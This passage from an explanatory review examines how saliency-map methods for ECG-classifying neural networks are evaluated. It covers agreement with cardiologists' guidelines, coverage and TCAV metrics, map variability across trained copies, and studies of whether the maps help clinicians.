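Each beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, when the upper chambers of the heart activate. The tall QRS complex follows when the lower chambers activate, and its highest point is the R peak. The T wave comes last, as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment runs from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave. The signal is normally close to zero in the ST segment and in the part of the PR interval after the P wave.

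### One lead out of twelve

In right bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches the right side of the heart late. When the block is complete, the QRS complex lasts more than 120 milliseconds, has an M shape in leads V1 and V2, and ends in a broad dip in leads V5 and V6. Turbé and colleagues took 6,877 recordings, 1,857 of which showed the block, and averaged the beats of each recording into one. They then trained their networks to detect the block from these averaged beats.

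Their example compares four maps of a Transformer's decision. Shapley sampling marked one compact region, which matched a shape cardiologists look for. It also showed that the network relied almost entirely on a single lead, although other common criteria use other leads.

The network's reliance on one lead is more useful to know about than its match with the cardiologists' criterion, because the reliance predicts a failure. If that electrode comes loose, the network may miss the block even though the other leads still show it. A hospital can check this by replacing that lead's signal with the same lead's signal from a healthy patient, and in a separate test replacing all the other leads but keeping that one. The match predicts much less, since the network might be responding to the M shape, the width of the complex or just its height.

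Shapley sampling suits this question because a second lead that worked equally well should also appear in the map, as with the two engine pulses.

### Scoring maps against the guidelines

A single patient's map could be an exception. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) scored 13 gradient-based methods over a whole test set. They trained four convolutional networks, one for each condition, on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs. All four were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.93 and 0.99.

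Two cardiologists marked the part of the beat that the guidelines single out for each condition. They marked the PR interval for atrioventricular block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, they marked the ST segment, which shifts up or down. They marked the QRS complex for right and left bundle branch block.

The test covers only patients whose condition the network correctly recognised. Gumpfer and colleagues took two beats from each recording, resampled them to 500 time steps, and measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside the marked part:

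$$\mathrm{Cov} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t\, R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R^+_{b,l,t}}, \qquad \mathrm{NCov} = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov} - \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{rand}}}{100 - \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $R^+_{b,l,t}$ is the positive relevance in beat $b$, lead $l$ and time step $t$, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the marked part and 0 elsewhere. The normalised version, NCov, is 0 for random scores and 100 for a map that lies entirely inside the marked part. For ischaemia, random scores have a coverage of 38.1 per cent. The coverage of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is 4.6 per cent, so its NCov is (4.6 − 38.1)/(100 − 38.1), or about −54 per cent.

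The table shows NCov for seven of the methods and for the ECG itself, treated as a map. The second column gives the average rank correlation between the absolute scores and the height of the signal.

| Method | Correlation with height | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
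| Gradient times SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0.67 | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| The ECG itself | 1.00 | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

SIGN multiplies by the sign of each sample, +1 or −1, instead of its value, so a small deflection can count as much as a large one. Only the three SIGN variants and gradient times input stayed above chance for all four conditions. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst condition because a hospital would choose one method and use it for every patient. Moving the edges of the marked parts by up to 10 time steps did not change the general ranking.

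Integrated gradients and LRP match the guidelines very well for bundle branch block, where the evidence lies in the tallest part of the beat, and badly for ischaemia, where it lies in a low part. Even the ECG itself, used as the map without any network, scores 42.3 for right bundle branch block. A map that marks the QRS complex in this condition is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the cardiologists' criterion.

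The plain gradient and gradient times SIGN have the same absolute scores, so their different results for ischaemia must come from the signs. Where ischaemia lowers the ST segment below zero, the plain gradient can be negative even though the segment supports the diagnosis. The measure discards negative scores, so the plain gradient's poor result may come from the measure as much as from the map.

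Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they developed SIGN and that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They argue that the comparison is still informative because all the methods explain the same networks, so differences between networks can't explain the gap between 4.6 and 63.8 per cent of relevance in the ST segment. They are right, but the gap doesn't show which map is closer to what the network does. It would be circular to choose a method because its maps match the guidelines and then cite that match as proof that a network follows the guidelines.

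The measure also doesn't distinguish between leads, because the marked part is the same in all 12. A network that relied on a single lead, as in Turbé and colleagues' example, could get a perfect score.

### Evidence that is missing from the signal

Some diagnoses depend on the absence of a wave. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting and the P wave disappears, so a correct map may have to mark a nearly flat stretch. *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data* (Frick, Glüge and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain its definition of a correct map, although its benchmark consists of artificial square waves.

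They measured the share of a map's relevance that fell inside the decisive region, as in the guideline study, and the share of that region the map left unmarked. On three of the four datasets, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did best and the plain gradient did worst. In the fourth, the signal dropped to zero in the decisive region, and integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion with zeros failed for the same reason as in the earlier example of the stalled machine. Grad-CAM++ also failed because, as Frick and colleagues point out, a stretch of zeros can produce feature maps of zero.

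A map could easily mislead an expert. If a network detects a missing P wave but the map marks the QRS complex, the map would still look reasonable to a cardiologist.

### Auditing a network

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, chose their method before comparing any maps with medical rules. To choose it, they trained two convolutional networks to predict the height of the P wave, R peak or T wave in each lead. A good map for the height of the P wave in V1 should mark the P wave in V1. The absolute plain gradient was the only one of four methods whose scores were highest around the right wave in all six experiments. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM tended to highlight the R peak even when the network was predicting the height of another wave. This may not be entirely wrong, since a network can use the R peak to locate the other waves.

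They then averaged the gradient maps of the 100 most confident predictions for each diagnosis. For past heart attacks in the front wall of the heart, both networks relied mostly on the start of the QRS complex in V1 and V2, as the diagnostic criteria suggest. A common rule for diagnosing a thickened left ventricle adds the height of the R peak in V5 to the depth of the dip after the R peak in V1. The maps marked the R peak in V5 but barely marked the dip, so they matched the rule only partly.

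A map can't show whether the network measures the width of a QRS complex. To test this, Wagner and colleagues collected recordings with a complex wider than 120 milliseconds and others without one, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values. The classifier gives a direction $v$ that points towards "wide". The test score is the share of recordings for which moving in that direction raises the class score:

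$$\mathrm{TCAV}_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\nabla_h S_c(x_i) \cdot v > 0\big]$$

$h$ stands for the internal values of one layer, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Over 10 trained copies of each network, with 10 directions each, a wide complex consistently counted in favour of left bundle branch block. Being over 75 also counted towards several diseases in some layers, and being female counted towards "normal". A map over time wouldn't show either influence. However, a direction can also capture whatever tends to accompany the concept, so the test doesn't prove that the network measures width itself.

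The audit also found a problem with the experts' labels. When Wagner and colleagues grouped the maps for one type of heart attack, one group consisted largely of milder cases, and for the smaller network 69 per cent of them were women, compared with 53 per cent overall. They examined ten of these women's recordings and concluded that they would count as normal variants under modern standards, so a network that matched the original diagnoses perfectly would have learned an outdated rule.

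### What agreement can and cannot prove

One argument for treating agreement as evidence is that it is unlikely to happen by chance. In the guideline study, the QRS complex takes up about 32 per cent of the beat, so random scores would put only about 5 per cent of their relevance on the QRS complex in V1 and V2. A mismatch can be even more informative. If a map marks a stretch before the P wave that contains only noise, the network may have learned to recognise the recording device, which an engineer can investigate.

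The main alternative explanation for a match is that the method favours tall waves, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose you think it equally likely that a network uses the QRS complex or something else, and that the method marks the QRS complex in 90 per cent of cases when the network uses it. If the method also marks it in 80 per cent of the other cases, a match raises the probability that the network uses it only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the method does so in 10 per cent of the other cases, the probability rises to 90 per cent. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when the experts rely on a low part of the signal that the method doesn't favour.

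Experts can also favour the wrong method. A faithful map of the network that recognises the recording device should look wrong to a cardiologist. The cardiologist would give a better rating to a method that marks the QRS complex regardless of what the network uses, and that method would hide the network's flaw.

People also tend to notice and publish the maps that agree with experts. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Signal or noise?* and show how much the available maps can vary. They trained 10 copies of a residual network for each of nine diagnoses, using 873,710 ECGs, and applied 12 mapping methods. All the networks were accurate, but maps from copies that differed only in their random starting weights had an average correlation of 0.52. An expert might therefore approve of one copy's map and reject another's. Some of this variation may reflect real differences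 between the networks.

The perturbation test by Arends and colleagues also casts doubt on Grad-CAM, which Wagner and colleagues describe as the most popular method for ECGs. The networks still had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 after the test altered the 30 per cent of samples that Grad-CAM scored highest. Altering the 30 per cent that SmoothGrad scored highest lowered the area to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

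Wagner and colleagues and Gumpfer and colleagues both average maps over many patients, which makes it harder to pick favourable examples. But one study used the most confident predictions and the other used only correctly recognised cases, so neither shows what the networks rely on when they are wrong.

### Do the maps help doctors?

A map could still be useful if it helped doctors make better decisions, but the few studies with ECG maps mostly collected opinions. In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues showed three clinicians maps for 100 patients with chest pain. Arends and colleagues report that the average rating for helpfulness was 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

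In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) asked two physicians to examine Grad-CAM maps of a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. Doctors can't do this, so the physicians had no rule of their own to compare the maps with. They found no wave that the maps marked consistently, and they trusted the network less afterwards. Storås and colleagues mostly blame the method, but the network was only 74 per cent accurate, so less trust may have been reasonable.

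*Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) compares maps over time, maps over frequency, and diagrams of heart murmurs as explanations for a heart-sound classifier. Clinicians first made their own diagnosis, then explained why they agreed or disagreed with the computer's. This qualitative study can show how clinicians interpret a map, but not how much the map improves their accuracy.

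There is more evidence for medical images. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four. In one of the 34 studies, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with computer assistance that included SmoothGrad maps. Such a gain may come from the computer's prediction rather than the map. The review also found that explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments, which is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable.

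Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, call the effect of ECG explanations on clinical decisions "largely unexplored". They propose randomised studies in which some doctors see only the prediction and others also see the explanation. The studies would measure accuracy, confidence and how often doctors overrule the computer's errors.

*Painting the black box white* (2022) describes an experiment in which ECG readers recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing a written explanation. Forty per cent of the explanations were deliberately wrong or partly irrelevant. Researchers could test maps in a similar way by moving some highlights to the wrong wave and counting how many readers change a correct diagnosis.
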